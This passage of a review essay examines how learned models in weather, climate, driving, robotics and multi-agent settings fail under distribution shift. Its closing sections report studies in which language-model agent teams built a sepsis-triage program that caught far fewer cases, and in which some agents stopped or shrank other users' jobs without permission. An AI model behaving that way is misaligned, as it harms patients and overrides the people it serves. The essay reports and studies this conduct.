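Both designs could help show whether a model can produce plausible extremes beyond its training data, but neither would show whether an ensemble can forecast, a few days ahead, that a particular storm will become stronger than any in that data.

### How much physics the learned models use

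The forecasts of record heat count against the strongest form of the fourth claim, that systems like the atmosphere require mechanistic models. WeatherNext 2 has no equations of motion, but it forecasts local heat records at least as well as one of the best physics-based systems. Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still have the advantage on records, but their review covers only peer-reviewed work, so it leaves out both October replies. It also relies heavily on Zhang and colleagues for its general conclusion.

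But the learned models in these tests depend on physics-based models as well as observations. They train on ERA5, which was produced partly with a physics-based model, and they start each forecast from an analysis that also depends on one. Researchers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations, which would better test whether data can replace physics altogether.

Combining machine learning with physics-based models often works better than using either alone. In one case that Messori and colleagues describe, researchers used the machine learning model Pangu-Weather to supply the large-scale weather around a detailed physics-based model of northern China. During the floods of July 2023, this extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days ahead.

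## Learned models inside climate simulations

Forecasters can check a ten-day weather forecast soon after issuing it, but a climate projection covers decades. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and a fifty-year projection takes about 73,000. A climate model has to get the averages, variability and frequency of extremes right, but not the weather on a particular day in 2070. It has to do this for an atmosphere with more carbon dioxide and a warmer ocean than any in the observed record. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out that climate modelling is itself a problem of distribution shift, which is an unwelcome exception in most uses of machine learning.

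Conventional climate models often use grid cells about 100 km wide, which are larger than most clouds and storms. A simplified scheme called a parameterisation therefore estimates the combined effect of these clouds and storms from the cell's average temperature, humidity and pressure. A hybrid climate model keeps a physics-based program, called the host, for the large-scale flow and replaces one or more parameterisations with a neural network. NeuralGCM, from Google Research, is a hybrid, while ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, replaces the whole atmospheric model with one network.

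### How an accurate component can break a simulation

Developers first test a learned component offline, the climate modeller's term for an open-loop test. The network receives recorded states of the atmosphere and predicts how fast temperature, water vapour and ice will change. In the coupled, or closed-loop, test, as *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) explains, the host model uses the network's predictions to advance the state of the atmosphere. The new state becomes the network's next input.

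Suppose that a cell holds 0.002 grams of cloud ice per kilogram of air, and that the ice is disappearing. A small error can grow like this:

1. The true loss is 6 millionths of a gram per second, but the network predicts 8 millionths. In an offline test, this is one tiny error among millions.
2. The host multiplies the predicted rate by its time step, say 300 seconds. The cell should keep 0.0002 grams of ice but ends up with −0.0004.
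3. At the next step, the network receives a negative amount of ice. No training example contained one, so the next prediction may be much worse.
4. The wrong amounts of ice and vapour change the heating, the heating changes the winds, and the winds carry the error into neighbouring cells.
5. If the host damps the errors, the simulation drifts into a slightly wrong climate. If it does not, the errors grow until the program fails.

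Noah Brenowitz and Christopher Bretherton described an early failure in 2019. They trained a network on a detailed simulation of storms and coupled it to a host model with cells 160 km wide, and the simulations crashed within a few days. The network relied on a close link between rain and the state of the air more than 10 km up. That link improves predictions in an offline test even if storms change the high air rather than the other way round. In a coupled run, an error in the high air can produce false rain and heating, which then disturb the high air further. Brenowitz and Bretherton stopped the crashes by removing the high-altitude inputs, although the average state still drifted slowly. Less context made the model more reliable in this case, which fits poorly with the third claim.

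### What long runs require

Instability is no longer the main obstacle. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) reports that several network designs inspired by a public competition ran stably when coupled to a coarse climate model with real continents. Extra input variables improved every design offline but had mixed effects after coupling. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) describes ACE2 as stable for thousands of simulated years. NeuralGCM needs an added constraint. In *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), all 37 NeuralGCM runs lasted from 1980 to 2023 with the global average surface pressure held fixed.

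In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) measured how offline accuracy relates to stability. Their network replaces the part of the climate model ICON that calculates how cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow form and disappear. They trained versions of it on up to 12 days of a detailed simulation and scored each offline with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Then they coupled each version to ICON to see how long it would run before failing.

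| Training examples | Network parameters | Offline R² | Stable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 340,000 | 0.69 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.74 | at least 10 years |
| 20 million | 7,000 | 0.68 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 88,000 | 0.71 | 2 years |

In Sarauer and colleagues' results, higher offline skill scores mostly went with longer runs, so their conclusion that offline skill is not a good measure of stability is slightly too strong. But the scores don't show at what point a model becomes unstable. One version lasted five days, while another that scored only 0.07 higher lasted at least ten years.

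The results in the table also depend on corrections that the researchers applied after every prediction. The simulations crashed within days unless a rule set negative amounts of water to zero. That rule let them run for years, and they completed the full ten years when the researchers also kept each rate of change within the range of the training data. These corrections typically affected fewer than 0.1% of grid points at any step, so they would barely change an offline score.

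This is good evidence for the second claim, because the same kind of network that performs acceptably outside the simulation loop fails inside it. The remedy also shows why a stable model is not necessarily robust. A network that is prevented from exceeding the rates in its training data will probably stay stable in a warmer climate, but it cannot represent a process that runs faster there.

All 12 days of training data came from the northern winter, but Sarauer and colleagues expected the network to work all year because the data covered the full global range of temperature, pressure and humidity. They tuned both the hybrid and the conventional version of ICON to match observed clouds and radiation. After tuning, both versions had a mismatch score of 0.14 in January, but in July the hybrid scored 0.47 and the conventional version 0.21. The researchers suspect that the network learned relationships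 specific to January, but they would need to train on July data to confirm this. The conventional version also had two more adjustable constants, which may have helped it.

### Warmer seasons in place of a warmer climate

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues turned this kind of seasonal difference into a deliberate test. They began by checking how far the atmosphere has already moved, using monthly global averages of temperature, rainfall, water vapour and the height of a pressure level in the middle atmosphere. They compared 1979–1988 with four later periods in the ERA5 reanalysis. Their main measure was the energy distance:

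D = 2·E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are random months from the old period, Y and Y′ are random months from the new one, E is the average over many pairs, and the bars denote the distance between two months. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To test whether chance could explain the differences, the researchers shuffled months between periods and recalculated D. Chance was a less plausible explanation for later periods. Neighbouring months resemble one another, so the test probably makes chance look less plausible than it is. It also does not show whether the shift is large enough to harm a model.

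A change of season is in principle a covariate shift, because summer and winter obey the same physics. To test whether this shift can stand in for climate change, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues designed 200 small networks of different sizes and settings. Each network estimated a month's rainfall at one place from temperature, water vapour and the height of the pressure level. In each of four regions, they trained every design twice, once on the cooler season of all years to test it on the warmer season, and once on 1979–1988 to test it on 2019–2025.

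In three of the four regions, designs with smaller errors in the warmer season also had significantly smaller errors in the recent years. In the remaining region, climate change had affected the designs too little to rank them. The seasonal test therefore looks useful for choosing between models. Whether it measures robustness is less clear, because some designs may just be better in all conditions, as Miller and colleagues found for image models. The change since the 1980s is also smaller than the change that end-of-century projections have to cover.

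Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then applied the seasonal test to components for hybrid models, including the five best designs from the public competition. They trained 336 networks, each on one season in one region, and tested them on the other three seasons. Because some seasons are harder to predict, they divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season itself. For all seven designs, this ratio tended to rise with the energy distance between the seasons, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.54. There were exceptions. For example, networks trained on autumn predicted changes in summer clouds better than networks trained on summer, apparently because autumn covers most of the summer range and extends beyond it.

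The study's evidence is too narrow to support its conclusion that no current emulator has learned the underlying dynamics well enough to generalise beyond its training data. The tests were all offline and covered components of hybrid models, not full emulators such as ACE2. Each network had also trained on a single season, whereas a network for practical use would train on whole years.

### Adding physical knowledge to a network

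*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Tom Beucler and colleagues, 2024) proposes reducing the shift by changing the inputs, for example from specific humidity to relative humidity. Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. At sea level, a kilogram of air that is 80% saturated contains about 21 grams of vapour at 30 °C and about 27 grams at 34 °C, so a network that never received more than 22 grams in training has to extrapolate in the warmer climate. Relative humidity, the vapour present as a share of the most the air can hold, is 80% in both cases, so the network receives a value like those in its training data.

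The substitution creates the overlap between old and new inputs that reweighting needs. It works only if clouds and rain depend on relative humidity in the same way in both climates, an assumption that comes from physics. In offline tests with three atmospheric models, Beucler and colleagues found that such inputs kept accuracy high across a wide range of climates. However, the networks in the seasonal test of hybrid components already received relative humidity and still lost accuracy.

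Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tried a stronger remedy on a smaller problem, which was to predict the sunlight absorbed at the ground and the heat that the atmosphere radiates down to it. They compared several models:

- A physical formula with 38 adjustable constants treats clear and cloudy skies separately and uses known laws of radiation. It lost the least accuracy between seasons, but it was the least accurate in the season it had been fitted to.
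- A plain network with 8.4 million parameters was much more accurate in its own season and lost accuracy quickly in others.
- A decomposed network has four smaller parts, for sunlight and heat under clear and cloudy skies. Each part receives only the variables that matter for its task, and an estimate of cloudiness from the physical formula determines how to mix their outputs. It held up better than the other networks and was more accurate than the formula.

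Even so, the plain network remained more accurate than the more robust models on every test, including the shifted seasons. It was therefore the better choice for predicting those seasons, just as Wayformer was the better choice despite its larger percentage loss. The ranking might reverse under a larger shift, which the experiment did not include. The physical formula is also far simpler than the radiation code in a real climate model, so its lower accuracy here is weak evidence about mechanistic models in general.

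### Warming trends in ACE2 and NeuralGCM

*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compares trends for 1981–2014 from 37 runs each of ACE2 and NeuralGCM with those in ERA5 and physics-based models. All the models received the observed sea temperatures and sea ice, which already contain much of the warming. Both learned models reproduced the rapid warming of the Arctic, as well as the warming high above the tropics that physics-based models exaggerate. ACE2 has no equations of motion, but it matched warming outside the tropics better than NeuralGCM did.

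Regional results were weaker. Both learned models underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the US Southwest. NeuralGCM and the physics-based models missed the drying of southern South America, which ACE2 reproduced. NeuralGCM had trained on every year of the comparison and ACE2 on more than half of them, so the study is an in-distribution test, as its authors stress.

*AIMIP Phase 1*, by Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), used a stricter test, in which eight learned models simulated the atmosphere through 2024 from observed sea temperatures. With one minor exception, their developers used no data from after 2014. NeuralGCM and three others reproduced the extra warmth of 2015–2024 fairly closely, while a version of ACE2 and two others fell short. Most of the models underestimated warming-related trends to some degree even in the training period.

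ACE2 and NeuralGCM thus changed places between the two studies, but the studies used different versions of ACE2. Rucker and colleagues tested a version that took carbon dioxide concentration as an input and was trained on data up to 2022. The AIMIP version did not have this input, and its training data ended in 2008. Henn and colleagues had banned the input because carbon dioxide rises so steadily that a network can infer the year from it and memorise which years had El Niños. This kind of shortcut learning would be useless for any future year.

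Carbon dioxide poses another problem because sea temperatures have risen along with it. The historical record therefore gives little evidence of what either would do alone, as in Pearl's example, where records could not separate the effect of a drug from that of the illness. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) report that their model reproduced 80 years of global temperature trends, but that its responses were "not entirely realistic" when they changed sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes a version trained on physics-based simulations with different concentrations of carbon dioxide. These simulations provide the interventions missing from the historical record, but the network inherits the errors of the physics-based model that produced them.

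The AIMIP protocol also includes simulations in which the sea is 2 or 4 °C warmer everywhere. The learned models' predictions differed from one another in these simulations, so they cannot all be right. Because there are no observations of such a world, researchers can only compare the predictions with those of physics-based models.

### An ocean from 6,000 years ago

In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained networks to emulate the ocean in a physics-based simulation of the pre-industrial climate. They then tested the networks on the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the year. They supplied the winds, surface heating and sunlight of that period and compared the networks' output with the same physics-based model's simulation of it.

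This is a mild test, because in every region at most 0.01% of the mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities lay outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of rising carbon dioxide. In the top 500 metres of the Pacific, the emulator reproduced the pattern of the change in seasons with a correlation of 0.87, but the change was only about two-thirds as strong as it should have been. A network that received the surface conditions without the state of the ocean reached a correlation of only 0.27, so the emulator had evidently learned something about how the ocean itself behaves.

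The emulator mostly failed deeper down. For the long-term temperature change between 200 and 1,000 metres, its correlation with the physics-based result was 0.01. It did not reproduce the slow cooling that spread through much of the ocean. This may be because training covered only four to eight months at a time, during which a slow trend in deep water hardly affects the loss. Lack of context is a less likely explanation, since the emulator received temperature and salinity for the entire ocean at every step. Subel and Zanna gave slowly changing variables extra weight in training, but the weakness remained.

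Subel and Zanna also saved versions of each network at several stages of training and found no consistent relation between a version's test error in the training climate and its skill on the mid-Holocene. For the two networks trained on the pre-industrial climate, further training eventually made that skill much worse. In the Pacific, their correlations fell from between 0.44 and 0.70 to averages of 0.21 and 0.12. The researchers noticed the decline because they had the correct mid-Holocene result to compare against, and they took their main results from an earlier stage. Nobody could choose a version this way when projecting the real future, because the correct result is not yet known.

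### Checks before the future arrives

Developers can rule out many bad models in advance. They can withhold recent years, swap seasons, simulate past climates, and check that a model conserves energy and water. They can also train a network on one simulated climate and test it on another, where a physics-based model provides the answer. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls success on the historical record necessary but insufficient. The same is true of the other checks, because a network that passes all of them may still respond wrongly to a combination of conditions that none of them included.

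In *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) note that a network built to copy a physics-based model is easier to validate than one that goes beyond it, because researchers can run the same diagnostics on both. Of 60 papers that had cited the emulator ACE2 by June 2026, only two used it to produce new knowledge in a concrete application. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the slow uptake of such emulators partly to poor communication between developers and climate scientists, so the low number is only weak evidence that the emulators are unreliable.

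Physics-based projections can't be checked against future observations either, and they also contain parts fitted to data. Sarauer and colleagues adjusted 17 constants in the conventional version of ICON, including one that governs how readily cloud droplets turn into rain, to match observed clouds and radiation. When they retuned the model with their network in place, the best value for the number of droplets in high clouds over land rose from 21 to 56 per cubic centimetre. They think the retuning partly made up for excess cloud elsewhere in the hybrid model, and such compensation may not hold in a warmer climate. A small set of constants in fixed equations is much less able than 340,000 network parameters to fit patterns specific to the training period. But this is a difference of degree, so the fourth claim cannot rest on treating physics-based models as unfitted.

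## Experiments with models that act and interact

Like a network inside a climate simulation, a driving model produces outputs that determine its next inputs. Developers still test most driving models on recorded drives first, because recordings are cheap, safe and the same for every model. Researchers let the same models drive in a simulator to find out whether a good score on recordings predicts good driving.

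### Recorded drives and simulated ones

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then had the network drive 25 trips through a town and weather absent from its training. Among the better half of the results, the correlation between squared steering error and completed trips had an absolute value of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar errors, one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them.

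The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included pictures from cameras facing 30 degrees left and right. Those pictures resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course, which a recording of good driving rarely contains. The error on them therefore partly measures how well a network would recover from its own mistakes.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger mismatch on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Every planner received the exact positions of nearby road users. The open-loop score measured how closely a plan matched the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. For the closed-loop scores, the planner drove for 15 seconds and earned points for progress, comfort and keeping clear of others. All scores run from 0 to 100.

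| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, other cars replay recordings | Closed loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open receives only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, yet it has the best open-loop score in the table. Open-loop tests can therefore reward a planner that ignores other traffic. In a version without the centre line, adding two seconds of the car's past motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the closed-loop score among reacting cars from 51 to 38. Continuing the recent motion predicts a human driver well, but it probably repeats the model's own errors when the model is driving.

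IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is more than twenty years old. It follows the centre line of a lane and sets its speed with one formula:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* a safety margin. Engineers choose a and δ by hand. With a = 1 m/s², δ = 4, a target speed of 15 m/s and a margin of 20 metres, a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 0.55 m/s² if the gap is 40 metres and brakes at 0.20 m/s² if it is 20 metres. The formula gives a sensible acceleration even in situations a human driver would never have created.

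These results support the fourth claim, that such systems require mechanistic models, at least for the planners of 2023. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, warns that the reacting cars also follow IDM and may favour it. But IDM scored almost the same when the other cars replayed recordings, so any such bias explains little of its lead. The benchmark favours PDM-Closed more clearly, because PDM-Closed simulates 15 variants of IDM and picks the best with a formula similar to the benchmark's scoring formula. Planners also receive perfect information about other cars, so the benchmark doesn't test the task of detecting them, for which there is no serious alternative to learned models.

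The mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop scores also has causes other than distribution shift. If IDM chooses a different lane from the human driver, it loses open-loop points even when both lanes are safe. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists such penalties for valid alternatives among the structural reasons for the mismatch.

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, scores single plans from recorded frames, but it checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress instead of similarity to the human path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results on both kinds of measure with results on Bench2Drive, which *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls the default closed-loop benchmark for models that drive from raw sensor data. For seven methods, the older measure of distance from the human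 path had no statistically detectable relation to the Bench2Drive score. For eight methods with NAVSIM results, the rank correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores was 0.90.

So a better open-loop test can rank methods quite well, but its scores are a much poorer guide to how well any of them drives. The eight methods scored between 83 and 94 on NAVSIM, but the share of Bench2Drive routes they completed without an infraction ranged from 16% to 70%. The two results for a method may also come from versions trained on different data, so the correlation is better evidence about methods than about a particular set of weights.

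### Why cars miss turns

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested six released driving models on 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. On NAVSIM's recorded frames, the four models with a current NAVSIM score planned 86–95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. When they had to drive the turns in the simulators, the same four passed only 9–68%, depending on the model and simulator, even under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

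Part of the loss came from unfamiliar simulators. For each of five models, including one that Gao and colleagues trained, the developers had trained the model or reported its results in one of the three simulators. These models passed an average of 64% of turns in the simulator their developers had used and 36% in the other two.

The cars' own errors also changed the data. Inside junctions, a model called garage planned a path more than a metre from the human one in 2–3% of frames when it started from the human driver's positions, and in 12% when it continued from its own. Increases like this make errors compound in imitation learning.

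Gao and colleagues then moved and rotated the cars to find out which errors mattered. They rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry to junctions that three models had passed. Rotation in the more harmful direction made the models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. Rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, whereas rotating the plan by the same angle in a random direction rescued only 3.

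A competent driver corrects a 4-degree heading error without noticing it, so this is brittleness. It is also good evidence that feedback makes errors worse. Coupling with other road users contributed much less, since at-fault collisions with other vehicles made up only about a tenth of the failures.

The same study provides evidence for a remedy. Gao and colleagues started from a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the turns in the AlpaSim simulator. Further training on recorded drives raised this to 51%. Training in the simulator with DAgger, in which a teacher labels the situations the model reaches by itself, raised it to 76%. In the two simulators they did not use for training, the pass rate rose from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the results by 9 to 15 points, so those examples account for part of the gain but not most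 of it.

Gao and colleagues tried a seemingly similar remedy, pushing the car off its line at turns and training the model on data from its return. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model that had trained equally long without the new data, but it passed no more turns when driving normally. Artificial mistakes are probably a poor substitute for the mistakes a model makes itself.

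### Robots and moving objects

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A common test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Good models succeed on these tasks more than 90% of the time.

In 2025, two groups slightly changed the LIBERO scenes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Senyu Fei and colleagues altered conditions such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position, and some success rates fell from 95% to below 30%. Changing the wording of the instruction had little effect, but only because the models largely ignored it. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Xueyang Zhou and colleagues found that models kept making the same grasping movements after the researchers replaced the target with another object or turned the instruction into nonsense. Some scores fell from above 90% to zero. This is an example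 of shortcut learning, since a model can succeed in training without using the instruction if each familiar scene nearly always comes with the same task.

In *LIBERO-Dynamic*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks and instructions the same but made the objects move at 3, 6 or 9 centimetres per second. The success rates of six models fell from 94.2–98.5% with still objects to 27.3–57.8% with moving ones.

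Some of this loss comes from delay, because the simulated world keeps moving while the model computes. If the model takes 60 milliseconds, it misses two simulation steps (0.1 seconds), during which the fastest object moves 0.9 centimetres. The robot may then carry out 16 planned movements before using a new image, which takes another 0.8 seconds, and the object moves 7 centimetres further. With the same weights, success rose from 39.3% to 48.4% when the robot used up to 6 planned movements at a time instead of up to 16. A faster computer or better scheduling can therefore reduce the loss without further training.

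Ren and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the one needed to test the third claim, which would vary only the context. They gave one version of the FastWAM-Joint model a single image, which can't show how fast an object is moving. They gave another version five images and the robot's last 16 actions. The table gives both versions' success rates with moving objects.

| Input | Trained with still objects | Also trained with moving objects |
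|---|---|---|
| One image | 40.6% | 49.4% |
| Five images and past actions | 45.4% | 67.1% |

Context alone added about 5 points and training data with moving objects alone added about 9, but together they added 26.5. This is the best support so far for the complaint about missing context, although context helped little without that data. The test used the same tasks, paths and speeds as the training with moving objects, so it does not show how well either version would handle a new kind of motion. In the nuPlan experiment, by contrast, extra history made driving worse.

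In *DPed-VLN* (2026), robots guided by general vision-language models with no task-specific training hit simulated pedestrians much more often when the pedestrians were walking than when they stood still. More detailed instructions did not make up for the lack of training among moving people.

Other results need more careful reading:

- *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) reports that a physical robot arm succeeded in 61.3% of trials on two static tasks and 28.8% on two dynamic ones. The best variant with added world modelling reached 82.5% and 65.0%. The static and dynamic tasks were different, so motion may not explain the whole gap.
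- In *VLA-Stem* (2026), success without a collision on a task called PickCube fell from 71.7% to 3.3% when researchers added still obstacles, and to 1.3% when they added moving ones. Nearly all of the loss came from the presence of obstacles and very little from their movement.
- Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested one model on three tasks with moving obstacles. It succeeded 95% of the time at placing an apple, 55.6% at pushing a peach and 5.6% at pushing a tomato, with 18 to 20 starts per task.

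Success may have fallen from 95% to 5.6% because pushing is harder for this model than picking up, rather than because the obstacles were harder. All three tasks belong to the same difficulty level, and the study did not run them with the obstacles standing still. The study's evidence on transfer is more useful. Training that had raised the model's average success among still obstacles from 66.0% to 74.5% produced 6 improvements, 3 regressions and 27 ties on the two pushing tasks. Chance could easily explain that difference.

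A robot that predicts its surroundings more accurately does not necessarily act better. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested a simulated robot with four learned models of its surroundings and the same planning method. The least accurate model had twice the prediction error of the most accurate, but three of the four led to equally good navigation within the study's margin. The robot had the most collisions when it used the model with the second-lowest error.

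Wang next made the planner avoid situations in which the model was uncertain, and collisions rose from 26% to 34%. Most of these situations were not dangerous. A small network that predicted collisions reduced the rate to 14%, and using the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle reduced it to 1%. The network was trained on single situation-action pairs, each labelled with whether a collision followed. These isolated examples worked quite well in this case because the labels described the outcome that mattered.

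### Randomised training

If developers cannot predict the conditions a robot will meet, they can train it under many different ones. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn a block to requested positions. The physical hand made a median of 13 successful turns in a row when the simulator had randomly varied friction, mass, sensor noise and other properties during training, and a median of zero when it had not.

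Codevilla and colleagues had a similar result when they randomly altered the brightness, contrast and noise of camera images during training. Without these changes, one of their networks completed 76% of trips in the training town and 4% in a new town. An otherwise comparable network trained with them completed 88% and 36%. This still left a large gap of 52 points between the towns, and designers can only randomise features they have thought of.

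These remedies are data-driven, which counts against the strongest form of the fourth claim. But a simulator of a robot hand contains equations of motion, so part of the learned controller's robustness comes from a mechanistic model. The physics reaches the controller through its training data, as it does in weather models trained on reanalysis.

### A new partner as a distribution shift

When several agents learn together, each one's behaviour is part of the data the others learn from. Suppose two copies of a delivery robot practise passing each other in a corridor. Both learn to keep right, and they never collide. If the robot then works among people and 40% of them keep left, it will collide with 40% of the people it meets.

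An approaching person may look to the robot exactly as in training, but keeping right now has a different result. This is concept shift, although it may again come from a missing input, in this case the side the person is heading for. A robot that had practised with both kinds of partner could learn to check first which side that is.

Micah Carroll and colleagues tested such a change of partner in 2019 with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks in a cramped kitchen have to make and deliver onion soup without blocking each other. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored highly together but much lower with people. Agents trained with a model that imitated recorded human players did better with people, but their advantage over the self-trained agents was smaller than when a second imitation model stood in for people.

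Training with varied partners can replace some of the data about people. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained a cooking agent with many partners from separate training runs, including earlier, less skilled versions of each. With human partners, it scored higher than agents trained with copies of themselves or with a model that imitated humans. The researchers used no human data and no theory of how people cook. Partner shift therefore does cause failures, but training with a broader set of partners can reduce them.

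Partner shift can also benefit the public. Economists had shown that simple pricing algorithms, each learning by trial and error to raise its own profit, can settle on high prices and punish a rival that undercuts them. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn, 2022) tested whether this behaviour survives outside the setting where the algorithms trained together. It consistently broke down against unfamiliar rivals, and the algorithms behaved like ordinary competitors.

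The algorithms learned to collude because high prices raised their profits. Collusion stopped in the new market, even though that incentive remained, because the learned strategies depended on how one particular rival responded to each price. When the researchers restricted the strategies that the algorithms could use, collusion became robust, because the algorithms could no longer adapt so closely to one rival. Algorithms that kept learning in the new market might also learn to collude again.

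### Teams of language-model agents

Language models now often work in groups, with each copy handling part of a job. A group may do worse than one agent because the situation is unfamiliar, because its members have different goals, or because the work is poorly organised. If new roles or rules fix the problem without any change to the weights, poor organisation is the most likely explanation.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for at least 95% of sepsis cases to be treated, at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. If 28 of 100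 patients have sepsis, treating the required minimum of 27 and discharging everyone else costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams usually chose less safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another.

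Srinivasan and colleagues found that programmers in a team tended to stay within their own module. Fewer teams tested the finished program on real data, and those that noticed harm were less likely to try to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the sepsis gap, averaged over models, from 24 points to 4, but the adjustment cannot prove causation and explained much less of the gap on the news task.

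Changes to the organisation provide stronger evidence because the researchers made them deliberately. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to give one programmer the responsibility and authority to fix any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

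All nine agents had the same goal, so conflicting incentives were not the cause. Distribution shift may have contributed, since developers mostly train and test safe behaviour in single agents. But the same weights behaved well when one agent was in charge of everything, so most of the problem seems to come from how the agents were organised. The results also fit Leveson's argument that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. The study covered only Anthropic's models.

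Copies of one model can also fail because they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each sent a request to resource A or B, or waited. A group could finish eight jobs if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to A and finished six jobs. The other seven groups sent almost every request to B and finished two to four jobs.

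When each agent in a group saw a different number, nine of the 24 groups finished all eight jobs, although the overall share of requests to A hardly changed. The problem was therefore not a shift in the data or a conflict of interest, and it would not have shown up in an average over separate agents.

Interests can conflict when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

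Selfishness does not seem to be the main explanation. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, but the episodes in which they did so usually had higher total value than other episodes of the same scenario. Opus 5 agents never did this. Inaction was a more common problem. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank jobs by value let teams serving four or eight users outperform the coordinator.

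In another setting, personal assistants shared a food order or a booking, and one user made a special request. The problem here was mainly technical. Other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent completing the order, but it reached that agent's working context in time in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73.1% of the reruns, compared with 45.5% without the rule.

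In a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents shared patient notes, which gave them the same information whether or not they could send direct messages. Teams without direct messages did better by 11.5 points in the episodes that both kinds of team ran. Clear instructions helped far more. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, when every agent was told to find urgent patients a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and make the booking before ending the call.

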